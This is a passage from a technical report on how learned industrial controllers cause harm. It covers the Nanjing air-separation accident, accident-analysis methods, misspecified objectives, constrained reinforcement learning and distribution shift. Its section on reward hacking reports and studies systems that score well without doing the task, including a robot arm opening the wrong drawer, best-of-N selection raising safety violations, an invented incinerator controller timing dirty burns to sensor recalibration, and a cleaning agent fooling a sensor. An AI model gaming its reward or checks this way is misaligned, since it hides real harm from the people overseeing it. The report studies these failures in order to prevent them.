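Yang and colleagues do not say whether the controller in the accident used this model. They call both controllers "industrial model predictive control", but the one in the accident was already running at the plant, and they present the other as new. *Automatic load change system of cryogenic air separation process* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier system with the same two layers and an identified model, and Shao worked on both projects. The controller at Nanjing therefore probably contained a fitted model, but published sources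 do not establish this. The other two questions needed for a record are easier to answer. The controller's output contributed to the harm, and on Yang and colleagues' account a correct output would have prevented it.

### Six hours at Nanjing

The faulty reading was the argon content of the side stream, which had a high weight in the controller's calculations. During an automated load change, the reading was 2.5641% below the true value. This is probably a relative error, because such streams typically contain only about 10% argon. A reading of 9.50% when the true value is 9.75%, for example, would give this figure, so the error may have been only about a quarter of a percentage point.

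In the published design, a false reading affects the path that the controller tries to follow:

r(t + k) = y(t) + (y* − y(t))(1 − e^(−kT/τ))

Here y(t) is the latest reading, y* the target, k the number of steps ahead, T the time between calculations and τ a constant that sets how gradual the path is. Suppose the target and the true value are both 9.75%, but the analyser shows 9.50%. The path then starts too low, and the controller raises the argon content when it should leave it alone. It stops when the reading reaches 9.75%. The operator's screen would show good control, but the true value is by then about 10.0%. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026), a study of equipment that splits water with an electric current, states the general rule that if the control law ignores a sensor fault, the measured value converges to the set-point but the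 true value does not.

The Nanjing plant used the argon content at the top of the last crude-argon column to indicate nitrogen blockage. The operators switched the controller off only after the argon content fell below 97% and an alarm sounded. Their manual recovery was slow, and the argon content fell below 92%, the level at which production has to stop immediately.

An instrument engineer also recalibrated the argon reading during the event. Yang and colleagues' wording suggests that this corrected the error and showed its size. The order of events in their account implies that the controller was already off by then. If so, the recalibration could not undo the controller's adjustments. It did give the operators a true reading and kept the controller from repeating the mistake when they switched it back on. By the time the plant was stable again, it had discharged a large amount of argon,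 its oxygen had been far below the required purity, and steel production had suffered.

### A chain of causes

The simplest way to analyse an accident is to put the events in order and ask whether the harm would have happened without each one. Yang and colleagues do roughly this and name three factors: the controller received false feedback, the operators did not understand its abnormal actions early on, and they were slow and inefficient once they took over. If the feedback had been correct, the accident would probably not have begun. If the operators had stepped in earlier or recovered the plant faster, the indicator might have stayed above 92%. The obvious remedies are to check the sensor more often and to train the operators better.

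The evidence for the first link is good but indirect. Yang and colleagues infer it by comparing the argon reading with the blockage indicator over time. The chemistry supports this inference, since a controller that raises argon in the side stream will tend to raise nitrogen too. But they do not report the most direct test, which would be to run the same controller from the same starting point with the correct reading. They also note that this type of controller can go wrong if nobody updates its prediction model as the plant changes, and they do not rule out that an outdated model made this accident worse.

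A chain of events also has no natural starting point. The analyst could begin with the false reading, with whatever made the analyser inaccurate, or with the decision about how often to calibrate it. This choice determines what the analyst recommends, such as a better analyser if the chain begins with the reading or a different maintenance policy if it begins with the decision.

### Where the model fell short

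*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces failures to an insufficiency in the trained model, meaning a weakness that may come from its training data or its structure. The weakness does no harm until a certain kind of input, called the triggering condition, exposes it and the model produces a wrong output. If no further check catches that output, the system takes an unsafe action, which can put the plant in a hazardous state. Burton developed this scheme for supervised learning, with pedestrian detection as the worked example, but he expects the principles to apply to statistical models and reinforcement learning as well.

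Most of the Nanjing accident fits this scheme. The triggering condition was a low argon reading during a load change. The wrong output was a set of adjustments that let nitrogen build up. Yang and colleagues mention no check that could have stopped these adjustments from reaching the valves. The hazardous state was excess nitrogen in the argon column.

The insufficiency is harder to identify, because the fitted model may have described the plant accurately. The weakness was in the controller as a whole, which could not distinguish an inaccurate analyser from a real fall in argon. Predictive controllers usually compare each new measurement with the model's prediction and add the difference to later predictions, on the assumption that an unmeasured disturbance caused it. If the Nanjing controller did this, the difference it calculated on each run was a sign of the sensor fault, but the controller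 treated it as a real disturbance and adjusted its predictions to match.

Burton also writes the safety requirement as a formula:

∀i ∈ I. A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A, the output M(i) must satisfy the guarantees G. Suppose the engineers at Nanjing had assumed accurate readings, as most control engineers do. The false reading then violated the assumption, so the formula does not constrain the output, and the controller still counts as safe. Burton's measured failure rate would also exclude the accident, because it covers only inputs that satisfy the assumptions. He notes that engineers must show separately that their assumptions hold in operation, but he does not pursue the point.

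In the Nanjing case, this gap is the most useful part of the analysis because it leaves engineers with two options. They can keep assuming that readings are accurate and continually check that they are, which requires some independent measurement, or they can drop the assumption and build a fault-tolerant controller, which still works acceptably when a reading is wrong.

Some of the checks that Burton lists would probably have missed this fault. One check detects inputs unlike those in the training data, but an argon content of 9.50% is an ordinary value. Another rejects readings that change implausibly fast, which does not help if an analyser drifts over weeks. A second measurement of a different kind is more promising. Al-Chalabi proposed measuring the nitrogen in the side stream directly, with an analyser that responds in under five minutes. Baba, Seki and Yuzawa (2007), in *Development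 of a Monitor for Nitrogen in Feedstream to Crude Argon Column*, report a monitor that measures it stably at parts-per-million levels over long periods. They recommend the measurement for plants that must follow changes in oxygen demand, as the one at Nanjing does.

The electrolyser study demonstrates the fault-tolerant option. It models the measured current as the true current plus a fault plus random noise, estimates the fault while the equipment is running, and compensates for it. This would be harder at an air-separation plant, because the argon content actually changes during a load change and the controller is adjusting ten variables at once. Yang and colleagues list fault estimation and fault-tolerant control as future work.

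### Which constraint was not enforced?

Both analyses so far look for something that failed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, instead treats safety as a matter of control in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. A system must stay within limits called safety constraints, and an accident happens when the people, equipment and organisations responsible do not enforce them. Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, summarise how this differs from traditional safety engineering. Accidents can result from interactions between parts that each work as designed. There is usually no single root cause, and an operator's error is a product of their working environment.

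At Nanjing, the constraint was that nitrogen in the argon column had to stay below the level at which the condenser stops working properly. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the next step in Leveson's method. For each part of the system, including the people, the analyst records its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the circumstances that explain them, and any flaw in its process model, which is the representation of the plant that guided its actions. The table applies this step to Nanjing. The responsibilities are inferred from each part's role, and the last column lists what Yang and colleagues leave open.

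| Part of the system | Responsibility | What went wrong | Flaw in its picture of the plant | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Change the oxygen load within limits | It adjusted the plant on a false reading | Argon content too low | Whether it also received the blockage indicator |
| Operators | Supervise the controller and take over if needed | They left it on until the alarm and then recovered slowly | They did not understand its actions | What their screens showed |
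| Instrument maintenance | Keep readings accurate | The reading was wrong during a load change | Perhaps a belief that it was accurate | When staff last calibrated the analyser |
| Alarm | Warn in time for people to act | It sounded only when a blockage had begun | Based on argon purity at the end of the process | Who chose the 97% limit, and why |
| Designers and managers | Decide when the controller may run | They let it rely heavily on one reading | Unknown | Whether they had considered a sensor fault |

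The entry for the alarm describes a problem that is absent from the other two analyses. The alarm worked as designed, but it depended on the purity of argon leaving the last crude-argon column, which falls only after nitrogen has accumulated. Al-Chalabi had criticised this kind of monitoring decades earlier, comparing it to measuring the accumulated effect of a control error rather than the error itself. An alarm on nitrogen in the side stream would have sounded sooner, and the same signal could have switched the controller off automatically.

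Including the operators' circumstances also changes the entry for them, because their slow reaction was partly a result of how the plant had trained them. The plant had a training simulator, but according to Yang and colleagues it reproduced only the process, not the controller. Operators could practise load changes by hand on it, but they could not see the controller make a mistake.

The method produces more questions than the other two, and at Nanjing the answers would have to come from interviews and maintenance records that nobody has published. It also does not rank the flaws it finds. The chain of causes is better for that, because it tests whether removing each event would have prevented the harm. Delfos and colleagues also acknowledge a trade-off between safety and accountability, because people who expect blame are less likely to explain what they did. If a technician at Nanjing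 had signed off a calibration without doing it, an analysis limited to circumstances would omit something the plant's owner needs to know.

### Which remedy would have worked?

All three analyses support better sensor checks. More frequent calibration would shorten the time a reading can stay wrong, but an analyser can drift the day after an engineer adjusts it. Comparing the reading with a second measurement would catch the fault while the plant is running. Burton's scheme leads most directly to a fault-tolerant controller, which would address the source of the problem but is the hardest of these remedies to build and test.

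The chain of causes and Leveson's method both lead to operator training as a remedy. Yang and colleagues compared two novices, one taught by their training system and the other by the plant's chief operator. In the last six of 27 examinations, the system-taught novice averaged 91.7 points out of 100 and the other 85.3. The system-taught novice also took over sooner when the simulated controller began to make deliberate mistakes. With only one person taught each way, these differences could reflect the individuals rather than the training. Even the fastest takeover came 114 seconds after the controller's first wrong decision, because the plant responds slowly and the effects take time to appear. Training cannot remove that delay, but it is the only one of these remedies that addresses the slow manual recovery.

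The case for an earlier automatic stop follows most clearly from Leveson's method. But switching the controller off during a load change leaves the operators to steady an unsettled plant, which they were slow to do at Nanjing. A stop would work better if a simple, verified program then held the plant steady or returned it to its previous load, an arrangement known as runtime assurance.

Measuring nitrogen directly in the side stream looks like the best single change because three of the remedies could use the measurement, although it would not have made the operators any faster. It would provide a check on the argon reading, give a fault-tolerant controller something to compare that reading with, and trigger an automatic stop before the argon product was affected.

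Engineers can also look for this weakness before they install a controller. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a simulated chemical plant for testing a language model as an operator. One of the test faults makes a reactor's pressure reading 1.2 bar too low. The model can change permitted targets and start equipment, but it cannot override the plant's protective shutdown. The tests therefore show how the model handles a false reading and whether the protection still works if the model responds badly. A similar test of the Nanjing controller, with an error of 2 or 3% in each important reading, might have shown how small an error could cause a blockage.

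### What evidence an investigator needs

Yang and colleagues base their account mainly on three recorded signals: the argon reading, the blockage indicator, and a signal equal to 1 when the controller was in charge and 0 when the operators were. Together with the calibration, these are enough to put the events in order. They do not show which adjustments the controller made or what it predicted would follow. General guidance on investigating accidents in process plants exists, such as the European Commission's *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood and Allford, 2025). When a learned component may be involved, an investigator also needs:

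- the exact version of the model and the software around it, including the parameters, weights and limits in force on the day;
- the data used to fit the model, with dates and the condition of the instruments at the time, since a model fitted to readings from an inaccurate analyser will reproduce its error;
- the inputs that the component received and the outputs that it computed, with its predictions and a separate record of what the valves did;
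- anything that the component carried over from one calculation to the next;
- every override, including changed limits, valves that operators had taken into manual control, and the times at which they switched the controller off and on;
- independent evidence of the true state of the plant, such as laboratory samples and the value that an instrument showed before anyone adjusted it.

The calibration mattered most at Nanjing. Without it, the logs would have shown a controller responding appropriately to a low argon reading, and investigators might have spent weeks examining the software.

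### Why replaying the inputs may not reproduce the accident

Investigators can feed the recorded inputs back into the same software to see whether it repeats the mistake. This test can fail if the recorded inputs differ from the ones the controller received. Plant archives often save storage by keeping averages or by recording a value only when it changes, so a controller that runs every half minute may have used values that the archive didn't keep. Correcting the recorded data can also spoil the test. If someone at Nanjing had applied the new calibration to the old data, the replayed controller would have received the true argon content and behaved properly.

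The component's output may also depend on earlier values. In the design that Yang and colleagues published, each calculation starts from the previous adjustments and the previous oxygen load, then repeats until the result stops changing. A replay that starts from different values may therefore reach a different result. Other learned components are harder to replay. Some continue to learn while they run, so the model that caused the accident may no longer exist an hour later. Some include deliberate randomness, as language models usually do. A large neural network can also give slightly different results on different hardware.

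Even an exact replay of the recorded inputs cannot show what would have happened if the controller had acted differently. Each reading at Nanjing depended partly on earlier adjustments, so if the replayed controller makes a better one, the next recorded reading still reflects the original adjustment. To test a remedy, investigators need a simulator in which the plant responds to the new actions.

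Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe such a simulator in *Dynamic load change operation education in air separation processes*, and their training system can add an error to the readings that the controller receives. Investigators could run it twice from the same starting point, with and without the error, to get a good estimate of how much harm the false reading did. The simulator would be less useful for finding errors in the controller's prediction model. It is built on a model identified from data, the same method used to obtain the published controller's prediction model. If the simulated plant and the controller share a model, every prediction will look correct, including those that would be wrong at the real plant. Investigators would therefore have to check the simulator against measurements from the plant, preferably ones not used to fit the model.

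## How does a badly specified objective cause harm?

The controller at Nanjing caused harm because it acted on a false reading. A controller with accurate readings can also cause harm if its objective gives a hazard the wrong weight.

### The price of exceeding a limit

Suppose a learned controller sets the temperature of a reactor that must stay below a limit. Every hour it picks the setting u that minimises

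J(u) = C(u) + P × p(u)

C(u) is the operating cost for the hour, mainly fuel, and p(u) is the chance that the temperature exceeds the limit during that hour. P is the sum the designer chooses as the penalty for an overrun. The last term is therefore the expected penalty, and P is the only number in the objective that represents the damage an overrun does.

In an invented example, running a reactor one degree closer to its temperature limit saves 100 euros an hour but raises the chance of exceeding the limit in any given hour from 0.1% to 0.5%. The designer set the objective's penalty for exceeding the limit at 10,000 euros, the price of a spoiled batch. But exceeding it also cracks the reactor, bringing the full loss to 1,000,000 euros.

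| Euros per hour | Safer setting | One degree nearer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | C | C − 100 | −100 |
| Expected penalty in the objective | 10 | 50 | +40 |
| True expected loss from overruns | 1,000 | 5,000 | +4,000 |

The controller moves nearer the limit because doing so improves the objective by 60 euros an hour, but this leaves the plant on average 3,900 euros an hour worse off. The controller would make the same choice with a more accurate model of the reactor.

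The penalty does not have to be exact. Any penalty above 25,000 euros would have kept the controller at the safer setting, because 0.4% of 25,000 is 100. The designer could therefore have underestimated the loss by a factor of 30 and still got the right decision, but not by a factor of 100.

With these numbers the reactor would overrun about once every 200 hours, and the engineers would soon find the mistake. A mistake that causes rare disasters is harder to find. If both chances were a thousand times smaller, and the penalty and the true loss a thousand times larger, the table would stay the same, but the first overrun would take about 23 years on average. Until then, the plant's accounts would show only the saving of 100 euros an hour.

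In some published reward functions, the penalty stops growing while the damage gets worse. *DCoPilot* (2026) includes a machine-generated reward for data-centre cooling. The score starts at 1 when the room is at its target temperature, drops by 0.2 for each degree away from it, and drops further with power use. The code then replaces any score below −1 with −1. If the power penalty is 0.5, a room 7.5 degrees too hot already scores −1, and a room 20 degrees too hot gets the same score. Designers restrict the range of rewards because extreme values can make training unstable, but beyond the cut-off, limiting the damage does not improve the controller's score.

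*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes a simulated polymerisation reactor with a fixed penalty of 1,000 for thermal runaway, however severe. The paper applies the penalty at temperatures below −50 °C, although a runaway reaction normally heats up. This may be an error in the text, but if the code contains the same condition, an overheating reactor never incurs the penalty.

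### Reward hacking, side effects and unsafe exploration

In reward hacking, a system scores well on its objective without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a waste incinerator's emissions analyser might recalibrate itself for ten minutes every hour and repeat its last reading until it finishes. A controller rewarded for throughput and low recorded emissions could learn to burn the dirtiest waste in those ten minutes, so real emissions would rise while recorded emissions stayed low.

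*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the cooling valves in a hotel. Its reward combines a comfort penalty, which stops growing once the temperature is 2 °C off, with a penalty for using more energy than a target. The designers considered adding a bonus for using less energy than the target, but set it to zero because it would have rewarded the controller for closing a valve while guests became very uncomfortable. The controller has so far only logged its advice on 104 units and has not moved any valves, so this is evidence of a fault the designers foresaw, not of an accident.

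A negative side effect is damage to something the objective leaves out, caused by a system that does its task as intended. Amodei and colleagues point out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) gives a simulated example of how a designer can avoid this. Its supervisory controller for a nuclear plant has to meet the grid's demand for power while reducing maintenance costs and staying within safety limits, and it uses a model of how fast the pumps wear out. With the power target alone, the controller would rate two schedules that met demand as equal, even if one of them ruined the pumps.

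Listing every such harm in advance is difficult, so Amodei and colleagues consider a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version penalises any distance from the starting state, but a system trained on it would resist changes it did not cause. Another version compares the outcome with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This fails where doing nothing is dangerous, as with a reactor that needs constant cooling.

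Unsafe exploration is harm done while a system tries actions to learn their effects. Amodei and colleagues class it as a problem of the learning process, because it can happen even when the objective is right. A perfect penalty for overheating does not prevent the first overheating if the controller learns about the penalty by incurring it. A controller that acts every half minute and picks a random action 1% of the time, a common way to explore, will take about 29 random actions a day, and one of them may be to close the coolant valve.

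That example is invented, but exploration does cause wear in physical robots. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a legged robot for research, warns that motors, gearboxes and structural parts have to tolerate this wear. Ali and colleagues had no permission to experiment on the hotel's guests, so their controller learns at night from records of past operation.

### Experiments with flawed rewards and simulators

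The best recent evidence comes from robot laboratories rather than factories. Some robots now learn from rewards given by a learned model, which uses camera images to score how well the task is going. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used one such model, Robometer, to train a simulated robot arm. The arm had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm, with a partly open drawer above it as a distraction.

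Before this training, the arm opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it pulled the upper drawer further open instead. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9 points. The researchers repeated the training with a reward based on the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened. With this reward, the success rate rose by 13.9 points. The wrong-drawer rate rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

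They then ran the trained controllers on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Training | Right drawer opened | Failed and opened wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting controller | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's scores on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The physical arm's wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 points higher after training on Robometer than after training on the simulator's record. The 95% interval is about 4 to 25 points, so the effect seems real but its size is uncertain.

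Two common checks missed the fault. The success rate rose during training, as it should, and Robometer seemed accurate because it scored a success above a failure in 85% of pairs. But in most of the failures, the arm achieved little. When the arm had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher in only 54% of pairs, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that limits how far a controller can move from its starting behaviour:

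new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

A larger β keeps the controller closer to where it started. In an invented example with β at 0.5, the right drawer scores 0.8, the wrong one 0.7 and other failures 0.1, with starting shares of 17%, 14% and 69%. The shares become about 37%, 25% and 37%. The wrong drawer's share rises even though the right drawer scores higher, because both gain share from attempts that achieved little. The same could happen to a picking robot if its reward model gave nearly full marks for putting the wrong part in the tray.

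Luo and colleagues also tried a fix based on this explanation. They redrew the simulated images with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, and had Robometer score those images as well. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little reward, and the fix removed most of the increase in wrong-drawer failures that training had caused, both in simulation and on the physical arm.

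General-purpose vision-language models, which interpret images and text, do worse at judging a robot's performance. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) finds that when such models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, provide a robot's only reward for learning, they fail mainly through reward hacking. The models repeatedly gave partial credit when objects were merely close together or aligned.

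A controller can exploit a flawed score without further training if it generates many actions and a second program chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this with deliberately imperfect scoring. In one group of human-safety tasks, raising the number of candidate actions from 30 to 75 cut safe completions from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. In another task, the robot placed a banana successfully every time, but violations rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. A plant that counted only completed tasks would have missed that increase. The researchers chose at least some of the tasks because they showed the effect strongly, so the figures do not measure how common it is.

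A flaw in an objective can also stay hidden until certain conditions occur. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated arm whose reward included a deliberate flaw, a bonus of 50 for keeping the tip inside a small region for 15 consecutive steps. Random movements were very unlikely to trigger the bonus, but a standard learning algorithm consistently found it once an episode had placed the target inside the region. A test with targets elsewhere would probably not have revealed the flaw.

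In other cases the reward is adequate and the simulator is wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, separates the two problems because they need different repairs. A bad reward usually needs rewriting, while a bad simulator needs its errors fixed or its missing limits added. *The Open Ant* describes a controller that earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, a movement the physical robot could not reproduce. If a valve controller learned a similar behaviour, switching constantly between fully open and fully closed, it could wear out the valve before anyone noticed that it had learned nothing useful.

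The data used to fit a simulator may also contain no example of the event that the controller must avoid. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined simulators of a four-legged robot that were fitted to ten recorded episodes in which the robot never fell. Singh then trained walking controllers in these simulators and tested them in a separate physics model. Controllers from every simulator fitted from scratch made the robot fall over or stand still.

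Making the simulator more accurate did not solve the problem. Singh also made 18 adjusted copies of a simulator that the robot's researchers had published. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but controllers trained in 13 of them failed. A good prediction score is therefore a poor reason to trust a controller trained in a simulator. The results do not show how often the controllers were exploiting a particular error and how often the simulator was just too inaccurate. All of these tests were in software, with one type of robot on flat ground.

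Ali and colleagues abandoned their first simulator for a related reason. They had built it from the hotel's records, in which valves tended to be open when rooms were hot because the old controller opened them to cool the rooms. For some units the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling effect of the valve. A controller trained on it could have learned that opening the valve did not help cool the room.

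### Why an average limit permits violations

A designer who cannot put a price on an overrun can set a limit on overruns instead. This is the idea behind constrained reinforcement learning, which in its usual form solves

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the average total reward per run, J_C the average total cost per run, such as minutes spent above a temperature limit, and d the budget for that cost. Many algorithms do this by maximising J_R − λ(J_C − d). The multiplier λ acts as a penalty, like P in the reactor's objective, but the training program adjusts it, raising it while the average cost is above the budget.

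The designer no longer has to guess the penalty for overruns but still has to choose how often to allow them. If the reactor's designer allows overruns in 0.5% of hours, the controller can run one degree nearer the limit and stay within that allowance, with the same expected loss as before.

Even a sensible budget limits only the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. A controller has no violations in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget, although one run in ten reaches four times the budget. A controller with a cost of 10 in every run has the same average, so the multiplier treats the two alike. If a reactor cracks at a cost of 50, however, only the second controller is safe.

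Five standard algorithms were also tested on three simulated navigation tasks, again with a cost budget of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the controllers exceeded the budget even on average. The one algorithm that met it had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. It had also largely stopped doing the task, earning a reward of 2.9 while three of the others earned about 25.

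On a task with many hazards, four stricter types of constraint did not help, and performance collapsed before the worst tenth of runs came within the budget. Several methods did succeed on simulated running tasks, and Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is because runs on those tasks could be both safe and highly rewarded. If a reactor is profitable only when run close to its limit, no constraint will make it both safe and profitable.

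Engineers usually need a limit that holds at every moment. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as h(x_t) ≤ 0 for every time step t, where h is zero or negative whenever the state x_t is safe. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead limits the highest cost reached during a run, so many hours of low cost cannot offset one severe overrun. This limit is harder to train for, because the algorithm has to predict future states and may become too cautious.

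A learned controller can violate even a strict limit, because it follows the limit only as well as it was trained to. Designers therefore often add a separate program that corrects unsafe actions. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a controller that first imitated the existing control system and then had its actions corrected caused far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on penalties in the reward. But *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that correction alone gives a controller too little feedback during training, so some designers keep the penalties as well.

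Constraints also cover only the harm that someone has thought to measure. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaning agent found two ways to get good readings from a cheap dirt sensor without cleaning properly. The researchers added a constraint against those two tricks, and the agent stopped using them. They could do this because they had already seen the tricks, but in a plant, the first sign of such a trick may be an accident.

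### Work pace as a missing cost

A throughput target can do harm in a warehouse even if it measures throughput correctly. Suppose software sets the pace r, in items picked per hour, and each item earns a margin m. If the software maximises m × r, it will choose the fastest pace the workers can keep up. The owner's real result is closer to m × r − S(r), where S(r) is the cost of injuries from strain and repetition. There is evidence that pace affects these injuries, but they can take weeks to appear, so they are easy to leave out of a target that the software checks every hour.

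*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, ILR Review, 2025) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, are those that make people miss work, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive-motion problems, which often lead to lighter duties.

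Applied to a single conventional warehouse, the two percentages imply a higher total number of injuries if it has more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones. A manager who counted only missed workdays would see an improvement even if the total rose.

In the 2023 working paper, Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to the faster pace of work in robotic warehouses. The university reports that these injuries increased sharply in busy periods such as Prime Day, which fits that explanation. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, which nobody has verified independently. People who worked alongside robots described the job as less exhausting, but some said they had to pick two to three times as many items as in conventional warehouses.

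An earlier investigation seems to contradict the fall in severe injuries. Reveal, a publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, found that serious injuries were 50% more frequent at Amazon's robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to Engadget. Both results could be right if Reveal counted injuries that led to lighter duties as serious, because Burtch and colleagues count those as non-severe.

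Amazon denies that more robots necessarily make its warehouses less safe. It says that between 2019 and 2025 its global rate of recordable incidents fell by 43%, and its rate of incidents that caused lost working time fell by 70% (IBTimes UK, *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots*, 2026). These figures don't separate robotic from conventional warehouses, so they don't show whether the difference between the two persists. They also start in 2019, when the study's main warehouse records end, so the study could be right about the earlier years even if Amazon has become safer since.

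The study compares warehouses with and without robots, not with and without machine learning, and it does not attribute the injuries to a learned objective. A manager with a spreadsheet can set a harmful picking rate as easily as a trained model can. To connect the injuries to a learned objective, investigators would need to know what set the pace at each site, whether that system had a learned component, and whether its objective included any penalty for strain.

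## Why do learned models fail in conditions they were not trained for?

A model with the right objective can still fail when conditions in a plant change. Such changes can cause distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which it is used. This can happen when a foundry buys metal from a new supplier, a cutting tool wears down, the lamp above an inspection camera dims, a sensor drifts, or a motor takes on a heavier load.

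Statisticians describe the conditions by how often each input x occurs together with each outcome y, and split this into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is the frequency of each input, and P(y | x) is the probability of each outcome given that input. A shift can change either or both.

A dimmer lamp mainly changes the inputs. The images get darker, but an inspector could still see a crack in a casting. A drifting sensor changes the relation between input and outcome. If a thermometer starts to read three degrees low, a reading of 80, which used to indicate a sound batch, now indicates an overheated one. Worn tools and new suppliers often change both. A worn tool leaves rougher surfaces, which changes the images, and a new supplier's metal may crack under a load that the previous supplier's metal withstood.

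The kind of shift sometimes depends on the model's inputs. A motor under a heavier load vibrates more even when its bearings are sound. If the model receives both load and vibration, the heavier load produces a combination that was not in its training data. If it receives only vibration, a level that used to indicate damage now comes from healthy motors, and no single vibration threshold can be right under both loads.

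A model can stay accurate when its inputs change if the relation it learned between inputs and outcomes still holds, and software can detect such a change from the inputs alone. When the relation itself changes, the plant needs new outcome data, such as laboratory results, to detect the change and to refit the model.

### Why accuracy can hide missed defects

Suppose a camera inspects one million parts, 100 of which are cracked. It detects 98% of the cracked parts and wrongly rejects 1,000 sound ones. Then a new surface finish reduces the detection rate to 80%, while the number of false rejections stays the same.

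| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked parts missed | 2 | 20 |
| Sound parts rejected | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 99.8998% | 99.8980% |

Ten times as many cracked parts leave the factory, but accuracy falls by only 0.0018 percentage points. The reason is clear from a formula given by Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, a study of bearing faults:

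accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × FPR − p × FNR

Here p is the share of parts that are cracked, FPR is the share of sound parts rejected, and FNR is the share of cracked parts missed. When p is 0.0001, an 18-point rise in FNR lowers accuracy by only 18 × 0.0001 = 0.0018 percentage points. A program that passed every part without inspecting it would be 99.99% accurate, better than the camera at its best.

A chart of accuracy would not reveal the change either, because the number of false rejections would vary by chance by about 30 from one million parts to the next, more than the 18 extra missed cracks. The plant also would not know its accuracy, because nobody examines the parts that pass. An inspector who pulled 1,000 of them at random would have about a 2% chance of finding even one cracked part. Sending known cracked parts past the camera works better. Out of 50 such parts, the system would miss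 about one before the change and ten after it, provided the test cracks resemble the ones the line now produces.

Researchers often report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher fault score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 50%, and it does not depend on how rare faults are. But a detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at the cut-off a factory needs. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a study from the car-parts maker Valeo and the chipmaker Intel, set the cut-off so that detectors missed only 2% of bad parts, then counted how many good parts they cleared. On one set of images showing more than 20 kinds of real defect, the detector with the best AUROC, 88.0%, cleared 16.5% of the good parts. None of the eight cleared more than 28%.

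### Why plant data contain few dangerous events

Engineers design plants to avoid dangerous states, and operators try to keep them out of those states. If a plant comes close to one, the safety-instrumented system usually shuts it down, and the record of the developing accident stops there. Sudarshan and Seider (2024), in *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0*, point out that the rare events behind chemical disasters therefore leave very little data, and that nobody may have thought of them beforehand. For example, the hazard studies at BP's Texas City refinery did not identify the root cause of its 2005 explosion.

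Ordinary operating data can mislead a model about conditions outside the range the data cover. In a hypothetical example, operators always keep a reactor between 150 and 160 °C. The reaction releases 100 kilowatts of heat at 150 °C, and this amount doubles with every ten-degree rise. A model that draws a straight line between the values at 150 and 160 °C is never wrong by more than about 9 kilowatts within that range, so it could pass tests on the plant's records. At 180 °C the model predicts 400 kilowatts, but the reaction releases 800. A controller using the model would provide half the cooling the reactor needs.

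Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, warn that models fitted only to data may not be valid far beyond their training conditions. A model built from the physics may extrapolate better. Engineers can also add a learned correction to a physical model, but when conditions differ drastically from those in training, the corrected model may be no more accurate than the physical model alone.

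Cautious operation also leaves little data on what would happen if nobody intervened. A reactor's cooling valve opens whenever the temperature rises, so the records contain hardly any cases of a warm reactor with the valve left shut. The same problem arose in the hotel that Ali and colleagues studied.

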